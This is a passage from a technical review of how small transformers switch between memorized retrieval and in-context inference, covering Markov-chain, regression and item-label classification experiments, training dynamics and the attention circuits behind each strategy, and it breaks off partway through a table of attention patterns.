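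In the Markov-chain task, early ascent and bounded efficacy seemed to need different pairs of strategies. In linear regression, the same sequence of predictions can show either effect, depending on which answers it is scored against.

Lin and Lee prove an upper bound on the error for a related case, in which both the inputs and the labels are closest to the group we want. One part of the bound shrinks rapidly as the other groups lose weight. Another part grows with the square of the number of examples as the chosen group shifts, then levels off. If the groups are narrow enough, the error is low for a range of context lengths, after the first part has shrunk and before the second has grown large. Lin and Lee derive a similar result for random labels and test both predictions on language models.

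Their calculations suggest that early ascent is more robust to noisy context labels than bounded efficacy is. With a predictor that expects noise of standard deviation 1, early ascent remained at every noise level they tried up to 1, but they report bounded efficacy only for levels up to 0.1.

### Do trained transformers follow this posterior?

The results so far describe an ideal predictor. To test whether a network behaves the same way, Lin and Lee trained ten-layer transformers on about 7.7 million sequences from their mixture. They varied the width of the groups, the number of groups from 4 to 20, and the number of coefficients from 2 to 32. The transformers' performance approached that of the ideal predictor, though matching it was harder with more groups or more coefficients.

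This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to combine re-weighting and shifting when its training data require both. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on a fixed list of tasks, which can minimize their training loss without adjusting the centre of a group. In Lin and Lee's experiments, every training sequence has its own coefficients, so the network has to make that adjustment.

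The blurred memorizing predictor described earlier has the same form as Lin and Lee's posterior, with one group per training task and the same input distribution in every group. Raventós and colleagues' transformers predict better than it on new tasks when trained on at least 8,192 tasks, so shifting stored tasks can't fully explain their performance, at least if every group has the same width.

Lin and Lee also found early ascent in transformers trained on two other kinds of data. In the first experiment, a small nonlinear network generated the labels. The inputs in the context matched a group that made up 10% of training, but the labels followed the rule of the other 90%. In the second, each input and label was one of six whole numbers, and each task added a fixed number to the input, wrapping around after the last number. The context again combined the typical input of a rare group with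 the rule of a common one.

The whole-number experiment is weaker evidence for a move from retrieval to learning than it may appear. Each group has exactly one rule, so its centre can't shift. The combination of input and rule in the context also has a prior probability of about 2.4%, so an ideal predictor can recover just by giving that combination more weight. In this case, early ascent requires only a misleading start and enough evidence to overcome it.

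### When examples resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent examples, but neighbouring parts of a real text tend to be related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression in which each input is correlated with those near it. If the query is independent of the examples, a context of ℓ correlated examples gives the same error as a shorter context of independent ones. The shorter length, called the effective context length, is

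ℓ_eff = ℓ · (1 + ρ) / (κ + ρ)

Here ρ is the variance of the label noise, on a scale where the noise-free labels have variance 1. To calculate κ, we add up each example's squared correlations with every example, including itself, and average these sums over the context. Independent examples have κ = 1, so the two lengths are equal. Any correlation makes κ larger.

For instance, suppose the correlation between examples a and b is exp(−|a − b|/2), which is 0.61 for neighbours and 0.37 for examples two places apart. For 100 examples, κ is about 2.15. With ρ = 0.25, the effective length is 100 × 1.25/2.40, or about 52.

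Letey and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax step, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. They assumed many input dimensions and correlations that extend over only a small part of the context. In their tests, the formula also approximated the error of more realistic transformers. When the query was also correlated with the examples, nearby examples carried extra information about it, so error fell instead, especially in networks with softmax attention.

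Letey and colleagues' result suggests that correlation between inputs could prolong retrieval, though they did not study switches between strategies. The average evidence that labels give for one stored task over another depends on each input separately, so correlation doesn't reduce it. But correlation makes a new task with many coefficients harder to estimate, because similar inputs repeatedly give information about the same combinations of coefficients. The model could then choose a stored task about as quickly as before but take longer to correct that choice.

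### One posterior or an abrupt switch?

In Lin and Lee's theory, a single formula applies at every context length, so the model never switches strategies. The terms "retrieval" and "learning" indicate which of the formula's two effects is larger. The later part of the change is also slow. In the one-coefficient case, group A's centre moves half the distance to the true coefficient after 800 examples, but nine-tenths of it only after a total of 7,200.

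A single posterior can still change quickly if the prior includes a broad group. Suppose we add a third group to that case, with 1% of the prior weight and the same inputs as group A. Its coefficients are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The broad group can fit the labels after a few examples, and each further example adds nearly 1 nat in its favour over group A. Its posterior weight passes one half at about five examples. The predicted coefficient goes from about −0.7 after three examples to 0.8 after ten, whereas without the broad group it would still be close to −1.

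The speed of the change therefore depends on how the model can represent an unfamiliar task. If it can only adjust the stored tasks, the change is gradual. If it also has a general method such as ridge regression, it can switch to it within a few examples, as in the earlier coin example. In both cases, the predictions come from one posterior.

For transformers trained on a mixture of broad and narrow groups, or directly on Lin and Lee's mixture, a continuous change is more likely, because they approximate the ideal predictor too closely to behave very differently from it. The case is less clear for transformers trained on a fixed list of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the blend of the two predictors changes rapidly but smoothly over training time and task diversity, rather than over context. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves a simplified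 attention model exactly, but also follows it over training.

The test suggested earlier, comparing sequences of equal length but different content, would also help here. It should use a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks, because both predictors still contribute in such a network.

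## What happens when the tasks are classifications?

In the Markov-chain and regression experiments, each sequence comes from one task, and the model needs the context to identify it. In the usual classification experiment, the model has to label an item, and it can ignore the context if it has memorized that item's label. Extra context therefore affects the choice of strategy differently.

### The item-label task

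In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built a classification task from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every character is a class with its own label, which stays the same throughout training. A sequence contains eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a query drawing. A 12-layer transformer has to predict the query's label.

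In many training sequences, three of the eight drawings show the query's character and three show a second character, so giving the most common label doesn't work. The network can either find the drawings that match the query and copy their label, or recall the label stored in its weights for the query's character. Papers call these "in-context learning" and "in-weights learning". We call them copying and recall.

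Both strategies give the right answer on such sequences, so only special tests can tell them apart.

| Test | Answer from recall | Answer from copying |
|---|---|---|
| Trained item with no match in the context | Correct | A guess |
| New item with a match in the context | A guess | Correct |
| Trained item whose match has a swapped label | The old label | The swapped label |

To test copying, Chan, Santoro and colleagues used two new characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1, with four drawings of each. They compared only the network's probabilities for those two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. To test recall, they used characters from training and left the query's character out of the context.

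*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) simplifies the task by replacing the drawings with random vectors and using only 32 labels. Its tests include new items and swapped labels. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) uses another test, replacing the vector that represents a word with a random one, which removes anything the weights have stored about that word.

Reddy also found that early in training, the network learned a cruder strategy of picking one of the labels in the context at random, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. So a network that gives a label from the context may not have matched the query to anything.

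### What more context can change

Wurgaft and colleagues treat each item-label pair as a separate task, so a single sequence contains many tasks. Their memorizing predictor averages the labels of all stored items, giving more weight to items closer to the query. It doesn't use the context, so its prediction doesn't change as more pairs are added, and recall alone can't produce early ascent.

The generalizing predictor here is a noisy form of copying, which compares the query with the items in the context. Copying gets harder as the context grows if the number of matches stays the same. In one setting used by Wurgaft and colleagues, items have eight dimensions and fairly heavy noise. We calculate that a true match then provides about 2.4 nats of evidence on average, while picking out one item among 127 takes about 4.8, so even ideal copying would often choose wrongly. Recall compares the query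 with noise-free stored items, which provides about 4.4 nats, but it has to search all the training items. Wurgaft and colleagues tested context lengths of 128, 256 and 384, but they trained a separate network for each.

A longer context can also make copying possible more often, because it is more likely to include the query's class. If there are 1,600 equally common classes and the context is random, the chance of a match is 0.5% with eight pairs, 6% with 100 and 63% with 1,600. Suppose a network copies whenever there is a match and recalls otherwise. Its average results over random sequences would appear to show a shift from recall to copying as the context grew, even though the network followed the same rule throughout. A test of context length therefore has to control the number of matches.

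### Repetition and class frequency

In the experiments by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, the training data strongly affected which strategy the network used. Increasing the share of sequences with repeated characters improved copying and weakened recall. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, because each character appeared less often in training. Giving each character several possible labels, with one chosen for each sequence, also improved copying. Using more varied drawings of each character improved copying too, which is more surprising because it made the characters harder to recognize. That difficulty hurt recall more than copying.

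No network kept both abilities until some characters were made much more common than others. Under a Zipf distribution, the class of rank r appears with probability proportional to 1/rᵃ, where a larger a makes the distribution more uneven. Chan, Santoro and colleagues rotated and flipped the drawings to make 12,800 classes. With a = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of draws, and a network trained on this distribution could recall their labels and still copy labels for new characters. Networks trained with a = 0 only copied, and those trained with a above 1 lost the ability to copy. None of the networks learned to recall the rare classes.

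The two abilities coexisted less fully than this may suggest. When scoring allowed every label instead of just the two in the context, the a = 1 network did relatively worse at copying because it was less likely to answer with a label from the context.

Reddy reproduced the main effects in a network with only two attention layers. But this network always ended up using recall if any training sequences had randomly chosen items, whereas Chan, Santoro and colleagues found copying even with 10% of such sequences. Copying alone can't solve a sequence without a match, so recall can reach a lower loss. When Reddy also mixed in sequences of new items with random labels, which recall can't solve, a single network learned both strategies.

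These results show how training data affect the strategy, but not how context length does. Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained and tested with eight pairs, and Reddy's standard setting was also eight. The fixed-label experiment in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also uses eight context items.

### A gate between recall and copying

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, propose a model in which a gate chooses between the two strategies:

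prediction = α · g(query) + (1 − α) · h(context, query)

Here g is recall, h is copying, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. Recall receives only the query item. Copying averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to the labels of items that resemble the query, and adds a small probability to every label. The gate receives the whole sequence, so α can differ between two contexts with the same query.

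Ideally, α is 1 if recall's expected error on that input is no larger than copying's, and 0 otherwise. A network can't observe its expected error, but during training it predicts each new example before updating its weights, so the loss on that example gives some evidence of it. Chan, Chen and colleagues prove that a gate trained on these losses with common gradient methods does nearly as well, over many examples, as always using, for each input, the strategy with the lower total loss on it.

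Recall improves as the network sees an item more often in training. With C possible labels and n training examples of the item, recall's average loss exceeds the minimum by about (C − 1) log n / (2n). If the context contains wrong labels and the network can't ignore them completely, copying keeps some error however long training lasts. One of the paper's examples has ten labels and eight context pairs. If seven of the eight pairs have wrong labels, these formulas imply that recall overtakes even the best possible copying after roughly 30 training examples of the item. If only one does, it takes well over 1,000.

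The gate learns from the strategies' losses during training, then applies what it has learned to a new sequence. The Bayesian weighting in the coin example instead compares how well two predictors have done so far in the current sequence. The gate can respond to context length only if length affected which strategy did better in training.

### Longer contexts and more matches

We can use a bound on copying's error to calculate what the gating model predicts for longer contexts. The bound depends on how much more weight copying can give to a matching item than to a non-matching one. In the same example, this ratio is at most e², or about 7.4. The table shows the smallest possible share of the weight on wrong labels, ignoring the small constant that copying adds for every label.

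| Pairs in the context | One pair has the right label | Half the pairs have the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 29% | 12% |
| 8 | 49% | 12% |
| 16 | 67% | 12% |

When the context contains only one match, adding more pairs makes copying worse but doesn't affect recall. The gate should therefore favour copying in short contexts and recall in long ones, which reverses the usual order of retrieval first and inference later. If matches make up a constant share of the context, the context's length makes no difference. At a given length, more matches favour copying.

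The size of the effect depends on how selective the network's attention is. If a match could receive 400 times the weight of another item, then with one match in 16 pairs, wrong labels could receive less than 4% of the attention, and a longer context would matter little.

### Tests with transformers

Chan, Chen and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers with ten classes of random vectors. Five common classes supplied 90% of the queries, and five rare classes supplied the rest. The context was a single pair, which matched the query's class 90% of the time. They used training sets of 64 to about a million sequences and repeated each experiment five times. To test for copying, they shifted every label by one place within its group, so that a model recalling labels from training would give the old label and a model copying from the context would give the new one.

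Networks trained on more data relied more on recall, and they stopped copying sooner for common classes than for rare ones. With intermediate amounts of training data, a single network used recall for common classes and copying for rare ones, so its strategy differed between items at the same context length. Doubling the noise in the items made their labels harder to memorize, and copying then persisted even with the largest training set. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 delayed the loss of copying but did not prevent it.

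Separate networks each trained with four context pairs, of which one, two, three or four matched the query. The network with one match never learned to copy, and copying was stronger with more matches. Other networks each trained with 2, 4, 8 or 16 pairs. With longer contexts, even networks that always had a match available came to rely on recall.

This agrees with the theory, but there is another explanation. A network trained with many non-matching pairs may never learn to find a match, rather than learning to copy but doing it less well in a longer context. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) provides evidence that context length affects learning in this way. In a related recall task, the training time before the ability appeared grew as the number of context pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made that time almost five times as long.

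Chan, Chen and colleagues obtained broadly similar results on Omniglot, with 20 common characters, 1,603 rare ones and two context pairs. Networks at first copied labels for rare characters, and did so less when trained on more data, but they never copied labels for common characters. With heavy noise in the images, the main network still lost its ability to copy, even though recall never had a lower error than a reference network whose training contexts always contained a match, so the comparison of errors can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, instead emphasize how quickly a network learns each strategy.

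### Does context length change the strategy of a trained classifier?

None of the main experiments on this task tests one trained network at several context lengths. The evidence that context length drives a switch is therefore much weaker here than for Markov chains and regression, where early ascent appears within individual trained models.

The closest test is a small experiment by Chan, Chen and colleagues on Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights. They trained it further on the home cities of eight people, then stated a different, invented city for each person before asking where that person lived. The original model always gave the stated city. The retrained model gave it for four people, the city from its training for two, and some other name for the remaining two. Adding a sentence about the weather before the question greatly reduced the probability of the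 memorized answers. This did change the context at test time, but the effect of a single irrelevant sentence is weak evidence about the effect of length in general.

Reddy's network would allow a better test. It has 65 possible positions, and an eight-pair sequence occupies 17 of them, starting at a random place. A context of up to 32 pairs would fit without using unfamiliar positions. An experimenter could include one match with a swapped label and add more and more non-matching pairs. If the extra pairs cause the network to switch from copying to recall, its answer should change from the swapped label to the old one.

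Longer contexts could have the opposite effect if many of their labels contradict the stored ones. Suppose there are two labels, and a predictor initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the usual labels applying, with a 1% chance of error in each. If the labels have changed, it treats both as equally likely. Each contradiction multiplies the odds that the labels have changed by 50, which raises the probability to about 5% after one contradiction and 71% after two. The predictor should then start copying. A network trained only on fixed labels never encounters such contradictions, so its training doesn't favor this rule. The gate could represent the rule because it receives the whole context, but learning it would require training sequences in which the labels sometimes change.

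## How do task diversity and training time decide which strategies compete?

A trained network can switch only between strategies it learned during training. In the Markov-chain task, those strategies depend largely on the number of training chains and training steps. A network trained on four chains shows no sign of bigram inference at any stage of training, so a longer context probably can't make the network use it.

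### How generalization appears and disappears

Park and colleagues compared networks soon after the induction head formed and found that those trained on more than 64 chains predicted new chains about as well as seen ones. This threshold rises with further training. In a network trained on 128 chains, error on new chains fell sharply when the induction head formed but later rose again, while error on seen chains kept falling. This happened because bigram retrieval was slowly replacing bigram inference.

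This temporary generalization, often called transience, occurred mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 2,048 chains, bigram inference still dominated when training ended at about 108,000 steps.

It makes sense that the network later stops generalizing, because the training loss covers only seen chains, and bigram retrieval predicts those better than bigram inference does. It is harder to explain why the network learns bigram inference in the first place.

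### What moves the boundaries

Park and colleagues' standard network represents each symbol with 64 numbers. When they increased this width to 256, bigram inference appeared only with 1,024 or more chains, 16 times as many as before. The wider network therefore favoured memorization, even though it saw much less data. It has roughly 16 times as many weights, so they trained it for only about a sixteenth as many steps to keep the total computation equal.

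Whether larger networks seem better at generalizing depends on what the comparison holds fixed. They seemed better when every network trained for 10,000 steps. Park and colleagues attribute this to larger networks learning more per step, and they consider equal computation the fairer comparison.

With two states instead of ten, even 2,048 chains were too few for bigram inference to dominate. Storing them takes only 4,096 numbers, fewer than the 5,760 needed for 64 ten-state chains. The choice between retrieval and bigram inference also matters less with two states, because 2,048 stored chains cover the possible chains so densely that retrieval should predict new ones well too.

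The input encoding also matters. When each token encoded both the current state and the latest transition, unigram retrieval disappeared. The network could count transitions without first learning to look at the previous symbol, so bigram retrieval became easier to learn and more accurate. Learned position embeddings, by contrast, significantly delayed bigram inference. These changes affect how quickly a network learns each strategy, even when it could represent all of them.

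### Why training stalls at simpler rules

Networks often use a simple prediction rule for a long stretch of training before they learn a better one. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain this with the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. The gradient for a weight combines the prediction error on each sequence with the prediction's sensitivity to that weight, then averages the results over sequences.

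Suppose the next symbol depends on the last two symbols, but a network uses only the last one and predicts the correct probabilities given that symbol. Its predictions are wrong on individual sequences, but the errors average to zero over all sequences from the same chain that end in the same symbol. If the effect of a small weight change on the predictions also depends only on the chain and the last symbol, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move the network towards the better rule that uses both symbols.

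Varre and colleagues proved that this happens at every shorter-history rule in a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of very long sequences and very large attention weights. They also trained such a network on 32-symbol sequences over five symbols, in which the next symbol depended on the last two. Both first-layer attention heads initially spread their attention evenly, then attended to the previous symbol. After a long plateau, one head shifted its attention to the symbol before that.

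The proof identifies where training slows down but doesn't explain how the network gets past the slowdown. Gibson and colleagues partly explain this for the step from unigram to bigram inference. In random ten-state chains, the probability of returning to a state after two steps averages 10.8%, slightly above the 10% expected if symbols were independent and equally likely. This correlation and another weak one push training slightly towards an induction head. When Gibson and colleagues removed the two-step correlation at the end of each sequence, attention to the previous symbol grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it, so early growth was much slower.

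The push weakens as training sequences get longer. For training on every position of N-symbol sequences, the theory predicts

time to form an induction head ∝ N / (log N)²

Doubling N from 256 to 512 would therefore make this time about 1.6 times as long. The prediction holds for plain gradient descent with a simple relative position encoding. The theory doesn't capture the effects of more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

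### A race between two circuits

A network can be memorizing while it is stuck at a simple rule. Nguyen and Reddy propose that whether it ends up recalling memorized labels or copying them from the context depends on which circuit develops first. They trained a one-layer transformer on contexts of 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, where the query always repeated one of the items. The network learned to recall labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and to copy them from the context when it had far more.

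In their simplified model, a feedforward network recalls labels, an attention head copies them, and the model adds the two outputs. Copying depends on two numbers: a, how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w, how strongly the copied label affects the answer. Early in training, they change as follows:

dw/dt = (c/n)(eᵃ − c₂w)

da/dt = (c/n) w eᵃ

Here n is the number of pairs in each training context, and c₂ is between 0 and 1. The quantity c is the average probability that recall alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls as recall improves, which slows the growth of both a and w. Recall leaves less error for copying to correct, but it doesn't take over any of copying's weights. If recall becomes nearly perfect soon enough, copying never develops.

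The time needed to learn copying is proportional to n. In separate experiments, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to memorize D items grew as roughly D to the power 0.7. Setting the two times equal gives

threshold number of items ∝ n^(1/0.7) ≈ n^1.43

The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the number of pairs multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. This applies to separate networks trained with different context lengths, so we can't use it to predict how one trained network responds to a longer context.

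The race also explains why networks with identical settings can end up with different strategies. The time to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value of a, so small random differences in that value can change the outcome. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either learned to copy early or never did.

Nguyen and Reddy's equations also give a way to test whether capacity is the limiting factor. If c falls fast enough that its total over unlimited training is finite, the network can memorize everything, and the outcome depends on speed. If the total keeps growing, some error always remains and copying eventually develops. The total was finite for every training set they measured, from 500 to 50,000 items, so limited capacity can't explain their threshold.

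A network that has learned to copy can later lose that ability. Recall keeps improving, but very slowly, because copying leaves little error to correct. In the simplified model, copying fades only if training penalizes large values of w. The penalty gradually shrinks w as recall improves and copying becomes less useful. In the Markov-chain task, bigram retrieval can replace bigram inference without such a penalty because retrieval has a lower loss on seen chains.

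### A trade between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same changes without describing any circuits. They treat training as a Bayesian comparison of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, in which simpler predictors start with a higher prior probability. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The complexity difference is

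ΔC = log 2 · (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ)

where K_M and K_G are the sizes, in bits, of the two predictors after compression. Wurgaft and colleagues compress the computer code for each predictor together with any stored tasks it needs. The network's predicted output is an average that gives the memorizing predictor weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and the generalizing predictor the rest.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalizing predictor because it stores no tasks. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, and this advantage grows with training time t and eventually outweighs its larger complexity penalty. More tasks increase that penalty and delay the switch to memorizing.

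Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free parameters, α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and kept the rest for checking. Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the mean R² was 0.97 for regression. The mean agreement with the transformer's answers was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urn task. The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, before the network resembles either predictor.

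Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

t* = [ΔC / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose ΔC grows as the number of tasks to the power 0.8, ΔL stays constant and α is 0.5. Then t* grows as the number of tasks to the power 1.6, so doubling the tasks makes generalization last about three times as long. In the urn experiments, t* also grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The networks trained on the most tasks memorized more slowly than predicted, which Wurgaft and colleagues link to the fading effect of their learning-rate schedule.

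Networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more and had smaller fitted values of β. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. But they fitted β separately for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width and doesn't predict how large it will be.

### Two thresholds in the Markov-chain task

Gibson and colleagues argue that speed and capacity both matter, but at different levels of task diversity. They found one threshold at about 94 chains and estimated another at about 7,000.

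When trained on fewer than 94 chains, the network generally memorizes them before an induction head forms. With more than 94, the induction head forms first, and the time it takes to form doesn't depend on the number of chains. To test whether the relative speed of learning sets this threshold, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of attention to the previous symbol, without changing what the network could compute. The threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they gave the second feedforward layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, which sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold.

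Between 94 and 7,000 chains, generalization is temporary. The time from its appearance until memorization takes over grows roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

where K is the number of chains. Above 7,000, according to Gibson and colleagues, the network never memorizes well enough to beat bigram inference. They also measured the share of chains that networks had memorized, which suggested that it would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations. Training loss was still falling slowly in these networks, which makes it difficult to establish that one will never memorize.

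To find out what limits memorization, they used the simplified network described earlier, in which a feedforward network turns an averaged summary of the sequence into predictions. Removing one hidden layer from the feedforward network lowered the threshold about tenfold, while changing the depth of the network that produced the summary had little effect. The threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the summary until the summary reached 100 numbers, one for each possible transition. The main difficulty therefore seems to be converting the summary into the right stored probabilities, rather than recognizing which chain produced the sequence.

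Capacity probably matters sooner for Markov chains because each chain contains much more information than a label. Storing 7,000 chains takes 630,000 numbers, while Nguyen and Reddy's feedforward network had to store only one of two labels for each item.

### Testing the explanations against each other

The effect of width doesn't help much to distinguish these explanations, because a wider network might memorize faster, store more or be penalized less for complexity, and any of these would favour memorization.

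The experiment that slowed one circuit is much more informative, because it left the network's capacity, the predictors' losses and their compressed sizes unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could fit the result only with new parameter values, whereas a race predicts the direction of the shift. The split between otherwise identical networks also favours a race, because the formula gives only one weight for each combination of training time and task diversity.

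The formula better explains why generalization later disappears. It fits three quite different tasks, and in the urn task generalization was temporary even in one-layer networks that never formed induction heads, so its loss doesn't depend on them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a strategy's complexity could be one reason a network learns it slowly.

The papers disagree more clearly about very high task diversity. In the formula, memorization eventually takes over as long as it has a lower training loss, although this takes extremely long if the two predictors are nearly identical. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks continued to move slowly towards memorization, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues reported. Gibson and colleagues expect this movement to stop altogether above about 7,000 chains.

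Distinguishing these predictions would require training networks close to that limit. Under the inverse-square law, ignoring an additional linear term in the published fit, generalization would last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. With the illustrative exponent of 1.6 used above, it would last about 18 times as long, which is not very different. With 6,900 chains, it would last 3,600 times as long as with 1,000 under the inverse-square law, and 22 times as long with the 1.6 exponent. But if the inverse-square law is right, such a network would take an impractically long time to memorize.

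### Can weights set by training explain a change within one context?

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula uses the same weights at every context length. Similarly, in the race Gibson and colleagues describe, training adjusts a single gate between circuits. A blend with fixed weights can still change its output as the context grows.

In the earlier coin example, the memorized coins land heads 80% and 20% of the time, and the new coin 60%. If the memorizing and generalizing predictors each keep half the weight, the KL divergence of their average from the truth is 0.020 with no flips, 0.012 after ten, 0.019 after 20 and 0.021 after 100. After 100 flips, the generalizing predictor is almost exactly right, but the memorizing predictor still pulls the average towards 0.8. When the weights responded to the evidence, the divergence was below 0.001 after 100 flips.

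Fixed weights therefore can't explain a nearly complete recovery on a new task. They could produce a small rise and fall in error if the memorizing predictor converged on a wrong task while the generalizing predictor was still improving. The early ascent in networks trained on 32 chains probably doesn't rule out fixed weights on its own.

The formula's close fit doesn't rule out weights that change with context either. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it on seen tasks, where both predictors approach the correct answer as the context grows. Once their predictions agree, changing the weights has almost no effect on the output.

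One could extend this by using η as the prior log odds and adding the evidence from the context, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation. By the earlier rough estimate, unigram inference gains about 0.3 nats per symbol over a wrong stored chain, so each additional nat of training preference for retrieval would delay the switch by about three symbols. The switch to inference would then come later with more training and earlier with greater task diversity. Networks partway through losing generalization would be good for testing this, because both bigram strategies still contribute to their predictions.

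## Which circuits carry out the strategies in small transformers?

Explaining how a network with fixed weights could change strategy partway through a context requires knowing which of its parts compute each strategy. The Markov-chain transformers are small enough for researchers to identify these parts.

A two-layer transformer keeps a vector for each position in the sequence. The vector starts as a code for the symbol at that position, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention adds a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. Then a feedforward network adds an output calculated from that position's vector alone, so only attention can move information between positions. Each position has a query and a key, and attention gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the current position's query.

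Unigram inference needs only the first layer. Attention spreads evenly over the sequence, so its output gives each symbol's frequency, and the feedforward network converts these frequencies into predictions. Gibson and colleagues found that the current symbol has almost no influence in this circuit. Unigram retrieval starts with the same frequencies but combines them with the current symbol, and the two feedforward networks together produce the correct row of a stored chain's transition matrix.

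Both bigram strategies need a second layer, and neither appeared when Gibson and colleagues trained a one-layer network. Ekbote and colleagues cite a proof that one layer with a single attention head needs exponentially wider vectors than a two-layer network to do bigram inference.

### Bigram inference: the statistical induction head

Edelman and colleagues showed how to build bigram inference from two attention layers. Each position's vector has three slots, each large enough for one symbol:

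1. The first slot holds the position's own symbol.
2. The first attention layer attends only to the previous position and copies its symbol into the second slot.
3. The second attention layer compares the current symbol with the second slot of every position so far. It attends equally to all the matches and writes the average of their own symbols into the third slot.

In the context ABAABA, for example, the current symbol is A. The second, fourth and fifth positions immediately follow an A, and they hold B, A and B. Their average is two-thirds B and one-third A, which are the bigram frequencies.

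The induction head in earlier work copies what followed the most recent occurrence of the current symbol. Edelman and colleagues call their version a statistical induction head because it averages over all occurrences. They trained two-layer transformers without feedforward networks, mostly on chains with two or three states. By the end of training, the attention patterns matched the construction, and the loss approached that of the best possible predictor.

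Gibson and colleagues' transformer included feedforward networks and worked slightly differently from the construction. Its second attention layer took its queries, keys and values mainly from the output of the first feedforward network, which the construction doesn't need.

### Bigram retrieval: encode, pool and decode

For bigram retrieval, the first attention layer again copies the previous symbol, but the rest of the circuit is different. The first feedforward network encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector, λ. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them over the whole sequence. The second feedforward network decodes the average, φ, together with the current symbol, into the transition probabilities of a stored chain:

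φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

Here ψ is the decoder and n is the number of pairs. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it summarizes which chain produced the sequence.

In the earlier example, the two stored chains switch symbol with probability 0.9 and 0.1. If λ is +1 for a switch and −1 for a repeat, then over a long context φ approaches +0.8 for the first chain and −0.8 for the second, and the decoder only has to distinguish these values.

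The encoder has to be nonlinear. If λ added one number for the previous symbol to another for the current symbol, its average would depend only on how often each symbol occurred, which is the same for both chains.

More context makes the summary more precise. In this example, the standard deviation of φ is 0.6/√n, which is 0.19 after ten transitions and 0.06 after 100. The circuit can therefore identify the chain more reliably as the context grows, even though it performs the same operations at every length.

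But an average doesn't record how many observations went into it. The contexts ABA and ABABABA both give φ = 1, although the longer one is much stronger evidence for the frequently switching chain. A network might recover the length from the first symbol, which has no predecessor. If that symbol has a distinctive vector, the vector's share of the average is proportional to 1/n.

### Disabling connections and swapping summaries

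To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues divided the transformer into 23 connections, with separate connections into the queries, keys and values. They ran it on 512 sequences and recorded the vector passing along each connection. They then replaced one connection's vector with its average over those sequences, which removes information about the particular sequence, and measured how much the predictions changed.

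They kept the connections whose normalized importance was above 0.25 and disabled all the others at once. They then added and removed individual connections to check the result. The circuit for unigram inference needed no changes, and the other three needed one or two. With only these connections intact, the networks kept much of their performance.

The two inference circuits came from a network trained on 1,024 chains and the two retrieval circuits from one trained on 32, so inference and retrieval circuits may not occur together in the same network. The simple circuit for bigram retrieval worked much worse in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, and adding single connections helped only slightly.

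Swapping summaries between sequences provides more direct evidence for bigram retrieval. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on sequence A and saved the output of its second attention layer. They then ran the network on sequence B, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. The network still predicted from B's current symbol, but it used the chain that had produced A. The swap also worked with 64 and 128 chains, so the summary appears to control retrieval there too, even if the surrounding circuit is more complicated. For unigram retrieval, swapping the output of the first attention layer had the same effect.

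Gibson and colleagues tested whether the summary identifies a stored chain or simply records the transitions in the sequence. They trained linear decoders to extract each kind of information and compared them with decoders for summaries designed to carry one kind or the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, the summary carried strong information about the chain's identity. It never carried more information about the transitions than a summary designed only to identify the chain would.

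### Attention patterns

Gibson and colleagues also measured where each layer attends. They calculated the share of first-layer attention that goes to the previous symbol, and the share of second-layer attention that goes to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They measured how widely attention spreads with

effective number of positions = exp(−Σᵢ Aᵢ log Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the attention weight on position i. This is 256 for even attention over 256 positions and 1 if a single position gets all the weight.

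| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Spread widely | No selective matching |
| Unigram retrieval | Spread widely | No selective matching |
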